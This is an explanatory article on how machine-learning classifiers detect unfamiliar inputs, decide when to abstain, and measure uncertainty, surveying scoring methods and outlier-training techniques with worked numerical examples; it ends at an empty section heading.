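# How machines can detect what they do not know and explain their own mistakes

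## What does it mean for a machine to know what it does not know?

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and no collection of examples contains everything a system will later encounter. Engineers say a system "knows what it does not know" if it has usable information about where its own competence ends. The subject dates back to the pattern-recognition machines of around 1970 and now includes image classifiers, medical software, vehicles and language models, whose confident false statements are called hallucinations.

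An image classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs can label a fox "dog" with 99% confidence without malfunctioning. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. With only two labels, it has to divide that 100% between cat and dog for every picture, and a dog logit 4.6 points above the cat logit is enough to produce 99%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airplane, which a cat-dog classifier may label confidently if the image happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs, although an airplane looks like neither.

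The fox example involves three tasks that are easy to confuse. Detection means noticing that the picture lies outside what the classifier learned. Acting means responding sensibly, and *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) sorts the options into abstaining, passing the case to another model, passing it to a human expert, and telling the user how uncertain the output is. Explanation means giving a correct account of why the classifier answered "dog", which here would have to mention that the training set held no foxes and that the network had no third label.

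A system that does one of these tasks well may still fail at the others. A detector can flag the fox while the software that uses its output continues unchanged, and a language model can fluently explain an error without describing its actual cause. The information in a network's internal state can also differ from what the system reports. Its middle layers might respond differently to foxes and dogs even though its two output numbers don't reflect the difference.

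### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

A system's training distribution is the range of inputs, and their frequencies, from which its training examples came. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or unfamiliar input, comes from a different source. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a category the system never learned. In a covariate shift, the category is known but its appearance has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a bicycle shown to a system that has no concept of one, and covariate shift with nightfall, which makes familiar objects look different. A cat-dog classifier should refuse to label a fox, because neither of its labels is correct, but ideally it would still recognize a dog at night.

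The boundary of the training distribution is less clear than the definition suggests. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, on increasingly brightened test images. The network labelled 93.7% of the original images correctly, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Someone has to choose the step at which the images count as unfamiliar. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications, since it is generally unclear which distribution to check an input against.

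The brightness experiment also shows that unfamiliar inputs are not the same as inputs the network gets wrong. At factor 2, the network still labelled four in five images correctly, so a monitor that rejected all of them would mostly discard correct answers. The network also mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on, even though no inputs could be more familiar to it.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would improve safety. They could simulate one because they knew which dataset each image came from. In the 18 tests that used wholly new categories, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the perfect detector missed every error on familiar images. That share depends heavily on the proportion of novel images. Suppose a network with the same accuracy gets 630 of 10,000 familiar images wrong and also sees 10,000 novel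 ones, all wrong by definition. A perfect detector would catch 94% of the errors. With only 100 novel images, it would catch 14%. When novel inputs are rare, as they presumably usually are outside benchmarks, most errors will be on familiar inputs.

Uncertainty is distinct from both error and unfamiliarity. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, which a network misread as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and "stone wall" with 88%, although the inputs were familiar. Li and colleagues found that networks are markedly more uncertain about ImageNet photographs to which several labels could apply than about the rest, even though these photographs come from the same source as the training data. A detector that treats uncertainty as a sign of novelty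 will therefore flag those photographs and miss new kinds of input that the network labels confidently.

### Chow's rule and calibration

The classic answer to the question of when a machine should decline comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Declining to answer is called abstention, or the reject option, and Chow's rule is to abstain when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. Let an error cost *E*, an abstention cost *R* and a correct answer nothing. If the most probable label has probability *p*, answering costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average. The machine should therefore abstain when

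(1 − *p*) × *E* > *R*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *R*/*E*.

If a mistaken diagnosis is 20 times as bad as sending the patient to a specialist, the machine should answer only when *p*, the probability that its diagnosis is correct, is at least 95%. If a mistake is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 75%. With two possible labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the machine should never abstain if abstaining is more than half as bad as an error.

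Raising the threshold lowers coverage, which here means the share of cases the system answers. (In conformal prediction, which outputs sets of labels, coverage means the share of cases whose true label is in the set.) Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject function alone. As the threshold rises, the system rejects each input at the point that matches that input's chance of error, so counting the inputs rejected at each threshold gives the error rate without checking any labels.

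All of this assumes that *p* is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The estimates need to be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 62 of them are right, so it is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if each answer really had an 80% chance of being right and the answers were independent, the number of right answers would typically differ from 80 by about 4. Now suppose the penalty is 4 points for an error and 1 point for an abstention, so the system answers only when its confidence is above 75%. At 80% confidence, it answers all 100 questions. If that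 confidence were accurate, it would make 20 errors and lose 80 points, compared with 100 points for abstaining on every question. It actually makes 38 errors and loses 152 points.

Good calibration would not be enough either. If the system had given each of those 100 answers 62% confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated on them, but nobody could have used the scores to pick out the 38 wrong answers to withhold. Calibration also describes a population of inputs, so it may not hold for an input from outside that population. A classifier can be right about 99% of the cats and dogs it labels with 99% confidence and still label the fox a cat or a dog with the same confidence.

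### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides abstentions into two types. In ambiguity rejection, the model abstains because an input lies between known classes or, more generally, because the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label. In novelty rejection, it abstains because the input is too different from the training data. If the cats and dogs are two clouds of points with a boundary between them, a blurred photograph of something small and fluffy lands near the boundary, where the clouds overlap. The fox lands far from both clouds, and possibly far from the boundary too, on the dog side. Many classifiers give higher confidence to points farther from the boundary, so a confidence threshold can reject the blurred photograph but accept the fox.

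Hendrickx and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the input, written P(Y|X). Novelty rejection needs information about P(X), the probability of the input itself, which most classifiers do not supply. A separate component can supply it, and Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical example in which such a component withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training data.

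The two types of rejection reflect two types of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real ambiguity or noise, and epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare guessing how a coin will land with guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person might put both at 50%. A dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word, which means "head", but reading can't reveal how the coin will land. They also quote the example of a weather forecaster who is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. The forecaster's uncertainty about the rain is almost entirely aleatoric.

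Ruggieri and Pugnana pair ambiguity rejection with aleatoric uncertainty and novelty rejection with epistemic uncertainty. This pairing is useful but slightly oversimplified. Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguity the regions where the model is too simple for its task, such as when it fits a straight line to a curved boundary, but this uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from not knowing the right model. Aleatoric uncertainty can also change, because it depends partly on which features are measured. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the data include one feature but separate completely when a second is added.

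Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. In Young's counterexample, every training example comes from region A, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region B, every label equals one hidden bit, 0 or 1, which has no influence on region A. Predicting a label in region B therefore involves one bit of uncertainty. The standard measure classifies all of it as epistemic, yet a million more examples from region A would not reduce it, while a single example from region B would remove it.

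The fox is a similar case, because more photographs of cats and dogs do not teach a classifier what a fox is, while labelled foxes can. Young also considers mixtures, with some noise added to region B's labels. If a fraction *η* of the data comes from region B, a sample much smaller than 1/*η* provides almost no help. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore better understood as missing knowledge that data *of the right kind* could supply. Definitions still conflict, however. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner left with two directly opposed hypotheses. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if one measures disagreement, and close to zero if one counts the remaining hypotheses.

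### How to score a detector

A novelty detector gives each input a score, which we can take to be higher for less familiar inputs. The most common measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three unfamiliar foxes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and four familiar dogs score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The fox scores higher in 9 of the 12 possible fox-dog pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

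A working system has to pick a threshold, and the FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) describes how a detector performs at one particular threshold. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measures the share of unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. If the detector accepts 950 of 1,000 cats and dogs and 400 of 1,000 foxes, the FPR95 is 40%. Both measures depend on which unfamiliar inputs the tester collected, so a detector that does well on foxes may do badly on wolves.

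Neither measure records whether the classifier's answers were right. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that testers should score a monitor on the errors it catches. When they compared six monitors across 54 test scenarios, scoring by errors caught gave different results from scoring by novelty detected.

### Programs with facts about themselves

Novelty detection developed alongside the reject option. Dubuisson and Masson wrote about "distance rejection" in 1993. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces the present field to Markou and Singh's 2003 work on novelty detection and to work from 2013 on open-set recognition, which means identifying known categories while rejecting unknown ones. The field's work on deep neural networks dates from about 2016.

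John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, approached the question through logic instead of statistics. McCarthy (1995) held that a robot will often have to conclude that it cannot decide a question from the information in its memory and must look outside. *Notes on Self-Awareness* (McCarthy, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a battery. One formula states that the machine knows it will notice if the battery runs low. Another states that the machine knows it might *not* notice, perhaps because a sensor is broken. McCarthy also wanted explanations, and wished that the theorem-proving program SNARK could observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas.

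In April 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a workshop on self-aware computer systems. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri's *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* distinguishes self-monitoring, in which a system checks and corrects its internal processes, from self-explanation, in which it recounts and justifies what it did. According to the report, neither requires a full model of the self. In one of the report's challenge problems, a system is asked whether anyone used radar to identify landmarks in a robot-vehicle contest. The system should work out that it does not know, that it needs someone who does, and that a particular roboticist may know the answer or may know whom to ask.

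This subject does not depend on whether machines are conscious. McCarthy used the word freely, but *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) defines consciousness of self as a program's having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. He also remarked that if advocates of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are right, robots will not need qualia to exhibit any behaviour that humans exhibit. Experiments can settle whether a classifier flags the fox, and whether the reason it gives for an error is the real one, without a theory of experience.

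## How can a classifier notice that an input is unlike its training data?

Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs work the same way. A formula turns each input into a number, an engineer uses familiar inputs to choose a threshold, and the system flags every input whose number falls on the wrong side of it. The usual threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, as in the FPR95, so an engineer can choose it for the cat-dog classifier using only photographs of cats and dogs, without any of foxes.

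FPR95 is measured with the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs fixed at 5%. Even a fairly good detector can therefore produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. For example, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% misses 30% of unfamiliar inputs. Given 10,000 familiar cats and dogs and 100 unfamiliar foxes, it flags 70 foxes but also 500 cats and dogs, so 88% of its alarms are false.

Everything else depends on the score. The simplest scores use numbers that a finished classifier already computes, and adding one requires no retraining.

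### Softmax and energy

A classifier turns its logits *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / [exp(*f*₁) + … + exp(*f*ₖ)]

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label as the score. They knew this probability was a poor measure of confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, and their CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of landscapes and rooms an average of 72%, although none of its ten labels fitted. But familiar images usually scored even higher, so the score was still useful for ranking inputs. The AUROC was 0.90 for digits against noise and 0.95 for CIFAR-10 images against the landscapes and rooms.

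The same score ranked the CIFAR-10 classifier's correct answers above its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.93. It did much worse when the unfamiliar material resembled the training data. For a program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and only 0.61 on weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

One weakness of this score is visible in the formula. Subtracting the same number from every logit divides the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Softmax keeps the differences between logits and discards their overall level. Consider a classifier with three labels and two inputs:

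| Logits | Top softmax probability | Log of the summed exponentials | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10.0005 | −10.0005 |
| (3, −5, −6) | 0.9995 | 3.0005 | −3.0005 |

Each logit for the second input is 7 lower than the corresponding logit for the first. The exponentials are about 22,026, 7.4 and 2.7 for the first input, and about 20.1, 0.007 and 0.002 for the second. In both cases, the largest makes up 99.95% of the total, so no threshold on the top probability can separate the two inputs, even though the network has produced far less evidence for its top label in the second case.

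Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

energy(*x*) = −log [exp(*f*₁) + … + exp(*f*ₖ)]

Low energy indicates that an input resembles the training data. Energy is closely related to the top softmax probability, whose log equals the largest logit plus the energy. Familiar images tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. Liu and colleagues show this with a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number, which had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

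Across six collections of unfamiliar images, replacing the softmax score with the energy score lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. On one set of scenes the FPR95 fell from 31% to 8%, but on close-ups of textures it fell only from 59% to 53% and the AUROC got worse. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, so most of the improvement was near the threshold that the FPR95 uses.

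Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer energy, arguing that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so that energy lines up with how probable an input is. This argument is incomplete because adding a constant to every logit changes an input's energy without changing the class probabilities or the training loss, so the loss alone can't determine how high or low the energy should be. Finding out whether energy works for a given network therefore requires experiments.

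### Distances in feature space

A network condenses each image into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features, before it computes logits. These numbers place the image at a point in feature space, so a detector can measure how far a new image lies from the training images of cats and dogs. This can flag an image of a fox that is far from both groups, even when softmax confidence is high.

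Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled each cloud as a Gaussian, the multi-dimensional version of a bell curve. They computed the mean feature vector *μ*_c of each class *c* and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around their class means and is shared by all classes. The score of an image with features *f*(*x*) comes from its distance to the nearest class:

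*M*(*x*) = max over *c* of −(*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)

The quantity after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the data's spread. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 4 along one feature and 1 along another, and the two features are uncorrelated. A point 4 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 1, which is ordinary, while a point 4 units away along the second has a squared distance of 16, which is very unusual.

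With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the FPR95 was 68% for softmax and 45% for this score. Lee and colleagues reduced the 45% to under 4% with two additions. They changed each image's pixels slightly in the direction that raised its score, which widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, and they combined scores from several layers of the network, using weights fitted on validation samples.

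The Gaussian assumption is the weak point. If the dogs form a crescent instead of an oval cloud, their mean lies in the empty space inside the crescent, and a fox that lands there looks like a perfectly typical dog. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real features and found that the classes were not normally distributed. Their alternative assumes no shape at all. It scales every feature vector to length 1, giving *z*, and measures the distance from the new image to its *k*-th nearest training image:

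*r*ₖ(*z*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

The system flags the image if *r*ₖ is too large. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50, so a fox image would pass only if at least 50 training images were close to it. The system has to store the features of the whole training set, but fast approximate search can search billions of them in milliseconds.

On five collections of unfamiliar images, the average FPR95 was 58% for softmax, 38% for both energy and Mahalanobis distance, and 29% for nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis results ranged widely, from 6% on one set of scenes to 84% on another. The features matter as much as the formula. When Sun and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the nearest-neighbour FPR95 fell to 11%.

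### Which scores are still worth using?

Each of these papers reports a win for its own method on its own choice of datasets. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods under common conditions and divided unfamiliar inputs into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, the near images show other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far images show digits, textures and scenes. They point out that most earlier test sets belong in the far group, which is easier to detect. The AUROCs below also cover ImageNet-1K, a version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories. The last row shows activation shaping (ASH), a 2023 method that removes many of a late layer's activations and adjusts the rest before scoring.

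| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Activation shaping | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method is best on every dataset. Activation shaping is the best of the five on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10, where it falls well below plain softmax. On near images, nearest-neighbour distance shows the reverse pattern. Seven years of work improved on softmax by about two hundredths on the near ImageNet-1K images.

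The original Mahalanobis score is now mostly of historical interest, since it is little better than guessing on the near ImageNet-1K images. A corrected version, relative Mahalanobis distance, also fits one Gaussian to all the training data and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian. It scored 0.898 and 0.922 on CIFAR-10 and is still a reasonable choice. Softmax, energy and nearest-neighbour distance remain the baselines a new method should have to beat, and softmax is very hard to beat on near images.

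Better training can improve detection more than a better scoring formula. Zhang and colleagues trained an ImageNet-1K classifier with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image and was not designed for detection. This raised activation shaping's AUROC on near images from 0.782 to 0.822.

### Training with real outliers

All the scores so far try to recover, after the fact, information that nobody trained the network to provide. A more direct approach is to show the network examples of the unknown. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), training minimizes a sum of two terms:

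loss on familiar images + *λ* × loss on outliers

Here *λ* sets how much the outliers count. For a classifier, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, the second term pushes the softmax output on outliers towards equal probabilities. The cat-dog classifier would also be trained on photographs of chairs, pumpkins and trucks, each with a target of 50% cat and 50% dog. An output of 99% dog for a pumpkin then gives a loss of 2.31 on the usual logarithmic scale, compared with 0.69 for an even split. The hope is that the network will also give near-equal probabilities for foxes, even though its training data included none.

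Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a large collection of web images as outliers, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. Outlier exposure reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 9%. Their variant, which penalizes familiar images whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low, reduced it to 3%.

These gains are much larger than any change of score had produced, but they depend on how the training outliers relate to the test outliers. If both contain trucks, the network only has to recognize trucks. Zhang and colleagues found this flaw in the first version of their benchmark, where the overlap "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

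With the overlapping categories removed, outlier exposure still raised the AUROC on near CIFAR-10 images from softmax's 0.880 to 0.948. But in a test with 200 ImageNet categories, it gained only 0.015 on near images and did slightly worse than softmax on far ones. Zhang and colleagues did not run the comparison for the full 1,000 categories because they could hardly find training outliers that didn't overlap with the test images.

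### Virtual outliers

Collecting and cleaning outliers is laborious, and in some fields none are available. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asks whether a system can generate outliers from familiar data. In the general approach, which Du calls unknown-aware learning, training minimizes the sum of an accuracy term and a weighted reliability term, and calculating the reliability term requires examples of unknown inputs.

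The first method, virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), dates from 2022. It makes outliers in feature space, so they are lists of numbers and never become pictures. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The system keeps the features of 1,000 recent training examples from each class and fits Gaussians to them, with a mean for each class and a shared covariance, just as the Mahalanobis score does.
2. It draws 10,000 random points from each class's Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as a virtual outlier.
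3. It passes the virtual outlier through the network's last layer, which gives logits and therefore an energy.
4. A small additional network *φ* converts energy into a probability that the input is familiar, *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*φ*(energy))).
5. Training adds a penalty of −log *p* for each real example and −log(1 − *p*) for each virtual outlier to the usual loss. The penalty is small when real examples get a *p* near 1 and virtual outliers get a *p* near 0.

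After training, *p* is the detection score. The second step produces points just outside a class, because the most extreme of 10,000 draws from a 512-dimensional Gaussian is only about 12% farther from the mean, in Mahalanobis distance, than a typical draw. Du wants the outliers there because they should teach the network to draw a tight boundary around each class.

Du tested VOS mainly on object detectors, which find and label several objects in one image. This is a realistic setting because a street scene may contain both familiar cars and an unfamiliar moose. For a detector trained on driving scenes and tested on objects from two other collections, the FPR95 was 81% and 79% with softmax, 60% and 55% with energy, and 44% and 36% with VOS. For a detector trained on 20 everyday categories, it was 57% and 59% with energy, and 48% and 51% with VOS. The detectors were as accurate on familiar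 objects with VOS as without it.

Only part of this gain comes from the careful choice of outliers. Du compared several sources of outliers for the detector of everyday objects, where energy alone had an AUROC of 0.837. VOS raised this to 0.887, and plain random noise in place of its virtual outliers gave 0.860, almost half of that gain. Outlier exposure with real images reached 0.902. Images from a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, gave no improvement over energy.

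Another of Du's methods, SIREN, suggests that outliers may not be necessary. It uses none and instead trains the detector to gather each class into a compact cluster on a sphere. With nearest-neighbour distance as the score, it matched the FPR95 of VOS on everyday objects and had a slightly higher AUROC, after 2.1 hours of training instead of 4.3. This is consistent with the large effect that contrastive training had on Sun and colleagues' results.

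VOS also did less well with ordinary image classifiers. In Du's test on CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 25%, compared with 33% for energy. In the comparison by Zhang, Du and colleagues, its AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were 0.877 and 0.908, practically the same as those of energy and softmax. The evidence for VOS is therefore stronger for object detectors.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, think that Gaussian sampling produces outliers that are too similar. Their method starts at the midpoint between two classes and generates each outlier by stepping from the previous one towards regions farther from the training data. It rejects any step that lands inside a familiar class. The resulting outliers range from similar to the training data to very different from it. Li and Zhang report a lower FPR95 than earlier synthesis methods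 on both CIFAR-10 and the 100-category CIFAR-100.

### Generated images

A virtual outlier is a list of numbers, so nobody can look at one and judge whether it is a sensible example of the unknown. Dream-OOD, which Du and collaborators introduced in 2023, produces pictures instead. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that converts a text prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and generates an image from that embedding.

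Dream-OOD trains an image classifier whose features line up with Stable Diffusion's embeddings of the class names, so that photographs of jellyfish end up near the embedding of "jellyfish". It then finds photographs at the edge of the jellyfish cluster, those whose *k*-th nearest neighbour is far away. It adds random noise to their features and keeps the noisy point that lies farthest from the training data. Finally, it gives this point to Stable Diffusion in place of the embedding of a word. The resulting picture still resembles a jellyfish if the noise is small, but becomes something else as the noise increases.

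Du generated 1,000 such images for each of 100 ImageNet categories and trained a classifier to separate them from real photographs of those categories. The classifier's average FPR95 was 39%, compared with 49% for both energy and VOS and 41% for nearest-neighbour distance. On CIFAR-100 it was 40%, compared with 80% for energy and 74% for VOS. Classification accuracy hardly changed.

The averages again hide a weak result on textures. With ImageNet as the familiar data, Dream-OOD's FPR95 on textures was 54%, compared with 13% for plain nearest-neighbour distance. This may be because training on pictures that are almost jellyfish or almost ladybirds does little to help a network recognise close-ups of cloth and brick as unfamiliar.

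Dream-OOD relies on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 5 billion captioned images, so it draws on a large amount of outside data that energy and VOS do not use. Du describes the method as needing only the familiar images and their class names, which is true of what the user supplies.

### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A system in use keeps receiving new inputs, and some of them are exactly the unfamiliar ones that it should learn to detect. Du calls this "wild" data and describes it as a mixture:

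P(wild) = (1 − *π*) × P(familiar) + *π* × P(unfamiliar)

Nobody knows which inputs are familiar and which are not, or how large the unfamiliar share *π* is. If 90% of the inputs are familiar, treating them all as outliers would train the classifier to flag ordinary images of cats and dogs as unfamiliar.

Separate And Learn (SAL), published in 2024, first filters the unlabelled mixture. It trains a classifier on the labelled data, then provisionally treats the classifier's prediction for each unlabelled image as the correct label. It uses that label to compute a gradient, a vector that describes how training on the image would change the network's weights, and subtracts the average gradient of the labelled images. The resulting vector should be small for familiar images, because the network has already learned from similar ones. Unfamiliar images should produce larger vectors that point in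 similar directions.

SAL then finds the direction *v* along which the remainders are largest overall, known as the top singular vector. An image's filtering score is the square of its remainder's length along *v*. For example, suppose three images have the remainders (0.1, 0.2), (−0.2, 0.1) and (3, 1). The third dominates, so *v* points the same way as (3, 1), and the scores are 0.025, 0.025 and 10. SAL sets a threshold from the labelled data, treats every image that scores above it as a candidate outlier, and trains a second classifier to separate the candidates from the labelled images.

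Du proves that both the filter and the final classifier make few errors if there is plenty of labelled and unlabelled data, the best available classifier makes few errors on familiar images, and the wild mixture differs enough from the familiar data. The last condition is the most demanding because it excludes new kinds of images that affect the network in the same way as familiar ones.

In experiments with textures as the unfamiliar data, the filter wrongly flagged 1.8% of familiar images and missed 17% of outliers when the familiar data was CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, a harder classification task, it wrongly flagged 3.7% and missed 30%. At the CIFAR-100 rates, if 10% of the inputs are outliers, about a third of the candidates are familiar images. Despite this noise, the second classifier's FPR95 on textures was under 6%.

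SAL's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 averaged 1.9% over five sources of unfamiliar images. WOODS, the 2022 method that introduced this setting, scored 7.8%, and outlier exposure scored 18.9% when it used the same unlabelled mixture as its outliers. The best method without wild data, activation shaping, averaged 42.8%. SAL was less accurate than the standard classifier on familiar images, at 73.7% compared with 76.0%, which Du attributes to SAL having half as many labelled images.

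The 1.9% figure comes from tests in which the unlabelled mixture contained images from the same collection as the test outliers. For example, a system that had received images of house numbers in deployment learned to reject other images of house numbers. This is useful for a camera that repeatedly records the same kinds of unfamiliar object, but it is easier than rejecting a kind of object the first time it appears.

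### Pretrained vision and vision-language models

The detectors described so far mostly rely on a network trained on little besides the familiar categories. Many engineers now start from a model pretrained on a large, general collection. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions to place each image near its matching text in a shared feature space. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, learned from images alone. Both supply general-purpose features, so an engineer can store the features of some cat and dog photographs and use nearest-neighbour distance without training a classifier.

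CLIP's categories are text that the user can edit. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat", multiplies the similarities by about 100, and applies softmax. If a picture of a fox has a similarity of 0.21 to the cat phrase and 0.24 to the dog phrase, CLIP calls it a dog with 95% probability, so the larger model still has the original problem.

But the user can now add phrases for things outside the task. If "a photo of a fox" is on the list and has a similarity of 0.30, it receives 99.7% of the probability, and the system can decline to answer. No one has to collect photographs of foxes. A list of several thousand nouns is easy to add, but it only helps the system detect things that resemble something on the list.

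An experiment by Du suggests that a pretrained model makes better training outliers from the edges of the known categories than from the names of other categories. Du had Stable Diffusion generate outliers from the names of the 900 ImageNet categories that the classifier had not learned. The resulting FPR95 was 44%, compared with 39% for Dream-OOD, which generates images from the edges of the known categories without naming new ones. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 50% and 40%. Most named categories are probably too easy to distinguish from the familiar ones to teach the network where its boundaries should be.

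Pretraining also changes what the benchmarks measure. Zhang and colleagues normally train each classifier only on familiar images, but they had to make an exception for CLIP and DINOv2. A cat-dog network trained from scratch has no foxes in its training data, whereas CLIP was almost certainly trained on many pictures of foxes with "fox" in the caption. If a CLIP-based detector rejects a fox, it has correctly applied the user's list of wanted categories. Testing its response to something new would require pictures of things absent from CLIP's 400 million training images, such as a product that went on sale after 2021.

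## Why do these detectors still miss unfamiliar inputs?

A detector is supposed to establish whether an input came from outside the training distribution, but the common scores measure either how strongly a classifier favors one of its labels (softmax confidence) or how far the input's features lie from the usual ones (distance scores). An unfamiliar input can have a confident label and ordinary features, so both scores can miss it. Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived and that no better formula will fix it.

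One study tested 14 networks with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data and three unfamiliar collections: other ImageNet categories, textures and photographs of wild species. The average FPR95 for softmax was 66.5%, which means that about two thirds of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

### Confident labels for unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues trained a small network to separate cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of them "truck", with the same spread of confidence that it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. A much larger network, trained on ImageNet, was just as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs. Familiar images could also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. When several labels could apply to each familiar photograph, the AUROC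 for telling these photographs from new categories was only about 0.6.

Language classifiers have the same problem. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was right 96% of the time. On sentence pairs taken from image captions, its FPR95 was 95% to 96%, no better than guessing, since a random rule that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts 95% of unfamiliar ones. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, it was 83% to 88%. The caption result is less of a concern because the caption dataset uses the same three labels, and few users would want BART to reject captions if it labels them correctly.

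If a fox and a dog produce the same logits, no score computed from the logits alone can tell them apart. Such a score can still be useful without measuring novelty directly, provided that unfamiliar inputs usually produce less confident outputs. They often do, which is why softmax is still a useful baseline. The argument therefore shows that logit-based scores aren't guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show that they don't work.

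### Features the network never needed

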